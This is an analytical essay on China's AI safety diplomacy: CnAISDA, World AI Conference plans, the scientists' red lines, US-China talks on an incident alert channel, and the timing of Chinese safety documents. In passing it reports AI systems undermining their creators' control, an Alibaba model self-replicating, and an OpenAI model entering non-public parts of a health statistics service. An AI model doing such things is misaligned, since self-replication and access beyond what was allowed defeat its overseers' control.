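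The Carnegie paper describes the scholars' concern as authentic but argues that the government backed them mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. This seems plausible, because several of the scholars had warned about AI well before there was a Chinese institute to lead. However, the paper draws on dozens of interviews, and if the founders were among those interviewed, they had good reason to stress their sincerity.

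Fu's case shows how hard it can be to separate the two motives. In an English-language newspaper article about the launch, Fu urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. Fu also defended open-source models as safer than closed ones because outsiders can find their flaws, and disputed the warnings of the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Fu may well believe that open models are safer, but this is also the most convenient position for China, whose companies lead in open models.

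### Safety and development aid at the World AI Conference

The 2025 conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Its safety provisions include tests that countries would mutually recognise, a system for sharing information about threats, and ways to trace misuse. The measures are sensible, but the plan names no body to carry them out. Concordia AI points out that the plan came from the conference rather than directly from the central government.

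Premier Li Qiang used the same conference to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its three announced goals were to cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance; none of them mentions severe risks.

According to Graylin and colleagues, 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. The reported members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, but no major Western democracy. The headquarters are in Shanghai. At the conference, President Xi gave the keynote for the first time in the event's nine-year history. He announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with South-East Asian and African regional bodies.

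Safety was one of the four themes of Xi's speech. Triolo considers the safety passage groundbreaking, and quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that it "could have been written by me". Another contributor, Kristy Loke, sees openness as central to the speech. The measurable promises all concerned development, though one of them, a thousand training places a year, is a modest offer to the entire developing world.

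The organisation is better understood as development aid and a bid for influence than as safety work. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators saw China's partnerships with 28 countries as a reason Washington suddenly wanted to talk about AI. Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended the conference, thinks China intends to compete with Western institutions, but that the programme could complement the United Nations' work. At a UN meeting in Geneva that month, governments had prioritised help with building AI capacity, while most non-government groups had prioritised safety. China was therefore offering poorer countries what they had asked for, so the offer is little evidence about its attitude to safety either way.

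Graylin and Triolo came back from Shanghai with different impressions of the safety debate. Graylin heard that laboratories treat safety as a compliance obligation, that regulators care mostly about content, and that proposals about loss of control would gain little support. Triolo saw a major change in thinking since 2025. Their impressions probably differ because they met different people. Graylin cites laboratory leaders and contacts close to the regulators, while Triolo mostly discusses institutes that test models. Graylin's prediction looks too pessimistic about officials, because two months later TC260 treated loss of control as a current risk in its new framework.

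### Red lines agreed by scientists

Scientists from China and the West have their own forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao helps to convene. Its members first met in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its developers about any of these abilities.

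The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025, just before the WAIC, and produced the "Shanghai Consensus". Earlier statements had mostly placed the dangers in the future, but this one said that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. It asked developers for safety assurances and called for red lines that outsiders could verify. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue and Fu signed it, along with researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

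The signatories can't impose these limits on anyone, and a senior scientist risks little by signing. Still, the red lines are hard to explain as promotion for China, because they apply to Chinese models too. Nine months after the Beijing meeting, the Fudan researchers announced that an Alibaba model had crossed the red line on self-replication.

Officials also met some of the foreign guests. Hinton discussed AI with Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of China's 24 most senior politicians. The official summaries emphasise balancing development and safety but don't list the risks discussed, so outsiders can't tell whether Hinton's warnings about loss of control had any effect.

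### Talks with Washington

The first official talks on AI between China and the United States took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the official AI talks did not continue after the change of American government.

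Export controls remained a Chinese priority. The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai in July 2026 was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several people also argued that laboratories short of computing power were more likely to cut corners on safety. They may be right, but anyone who wants chips has an incentive to make this argument. The Carnegie Endowment advised Washington to reject any exchange of chips for safety promises.

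Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new government dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion. Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced they would set up an incident channel and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

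China thus accepted the channel without any announced concession on chips, which suggests that it has other interests in these talks besides chips. But it may have agreed for the sake of trade. The two countries extended a trade truce by two months at the same summit, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that their first AI dialogue was part of their trade consultations.

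The agreement contains very little. The governments don't even use the same name for its subject, which the White House calls "super intelligence" and China still calls AI. By 17 November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nobody has said, for example, whether the United States would have to tell China about a case like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. Without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

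Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on safety and for human control of AI, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls continued, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By early December, no public report of the promised November round had appeared.

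Xi gave up nothing by calling for coordination, and the call made China look like the more responsible power. But if a Chinese model escaped its developer's control, an honest report through the alert channel would embarrass the company and the government, and might reveal what the model could do. China's first report of such an incident will therefore be much better evidence of its priorities than any speech.

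### China's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, several American technology executives warned that the most advanced AI could escape human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would require cooperation with China. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on terms set by American companies.

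The reply is weak evidence of how seriously Beijing takes the risks, because Amodei also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible and supported controls on advanced chips. If everyone slowed down equally, China would stay behind, and with fewer chips it might fall further behind. A government that feared losing control of AI could refuse those terms as readily as one that didn't. Washington wasn't offering them either, since Trump had just called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax".

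TC260 published version 3.0 of its safety framework within days of the foreign ministry's reply. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who seems to work for Concordia AI, saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. Both worry about autonomous agents, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. They disagree about who should slow down and who would benefit. No Chinese official is known to have proposed a slowdown on other terms. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that either government was ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

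### How much of this is positioning?

Elmgren and colleagues make a fairly strong case that CnAISDA serves China's standing abroad. They describe it as a platform for engagement rather than supervision, and judge that safety comes second to development in China's domestic policy and diplomacy. Eight months after CnAISDA's launch, its website was still only in English. Colville is similarly sceptical about the English-language paper that Shanghai AI Laboratory published during the 2025 WAIC. Graylin agrees with sceptics about China's motives, but thinks the United States should test China's offers anyway.

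Diplomacy is a weaker explanation for documents that Chinese officials wrote for each other. In 2021, two years before the first AI safety summit, a science ministry advisory body led by Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. In April 2025, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI. The official summary called for systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", and five months later TC260 published its guidelines on AI emergencies. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the session, warned at WAIC that summer that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control.

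Some of these Chinese texts are weaker evidence than they seem. The Third Plenum's call for supervision didn't name any frontier risks, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. The emergency guidelines show that officials were preparing for AI accidents in China, but not that they were considering loss of control.

Singer and colleagues doubt the government's motives, but they also make the best argument against dismissing the diplomacy. They think ideas about safety spread through contacts between experts, and Chinese institutions then adapt them to local needs. On this view, a government that creates a body to impress foreigners also gives the experts inside it a title, access and a reason for officials to listen to them. Triolo sees the beginnings of such a system in the division of work between Shanghai, where researchers build tests,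 and Beijing, where they define the risks and standards.

The Geneva channel disappeared within a year or so, and CnAISDA could easily fade too if foreign interest declined, because it has no staff of its own to defend it. Any lasting result of Chinese diplomacy will probably be in CnAISDA's member institutions, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, which would keep their employees and tests even if CnAISDA closed.

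### What the dates can prove

Chinese safety documents often appear close to a summit, and sometimes close to a legal deadline as well.

| Document or step | Date | Summit or conference | Deadline for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA commitments | December 2024 | Paris summit, February 2025 | None |
| Launch of CnAISDA | February 2025 | Paris summit, same week | None |
| Shanghai framework and first test report | July 2025 | WAIC, 26–28 July | EU duties from 2 August 2025 |
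| Shanghai test report, version 1.5 | February 2026 | New Delhi AI summit, same month | None |
| Shanghai framework, version 2.0 | July 2026 | WAIC, from 17 July | EU enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Staged release of GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | None that month | EU enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| TC260 framework, version 3.0 | September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, from 24 September | None |
| DeepSeek's risk policy | 3 December 2026 | Two weeks after the Shenzhen meeting | Four months after EU enforcement began |

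Many of these matches could be coincidences. In 2026 there were at least five relevant events: the New Delhi summit, the WAIC, and the three meetings between Trump and Xi. If documents published up to four weeks before or after an event count as well timed, each event covers eight weeks. Five events then cover 40 of the year's 52 weeks, as long as the periods don't overlap, so about three-quarters of documents published on random dates would seem well timed.

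The timing is more informative when a release coincides exactly with a summit or conference. Clearly, CnAISDA's founders chose to launch it at the Paris summit, and Shanghai AI Laboratory held its 2025 results for the conference in its own city. This explains when the laboratory published its results, but not why it ran the tests. TC260 publishes its framework every September, whether or not there is a summit.

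Timing also can't show whether a lab was motivated by diplomacy or compliance when it fits both. In July 2025 and July 2026, the WAIC took place shortly before new European rules or powers took effect. The conference more likely explains the Shanghai framework, because the laboratory wrote it as guidance for other developers. European law explains DeepSeek's policy somewhat better, because the policy uses European vocabulary and DeepSeek didn't present it at a summit.

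Zhipu didn't tie the release of GLM-5.3 to a diplomatic event either. Companies mostly follow their product schedules, while institutes and associations save announcements for conferences. A wish to impress foreign governments therefore explains the timing of the institutes' reports better than what companies do with their models.
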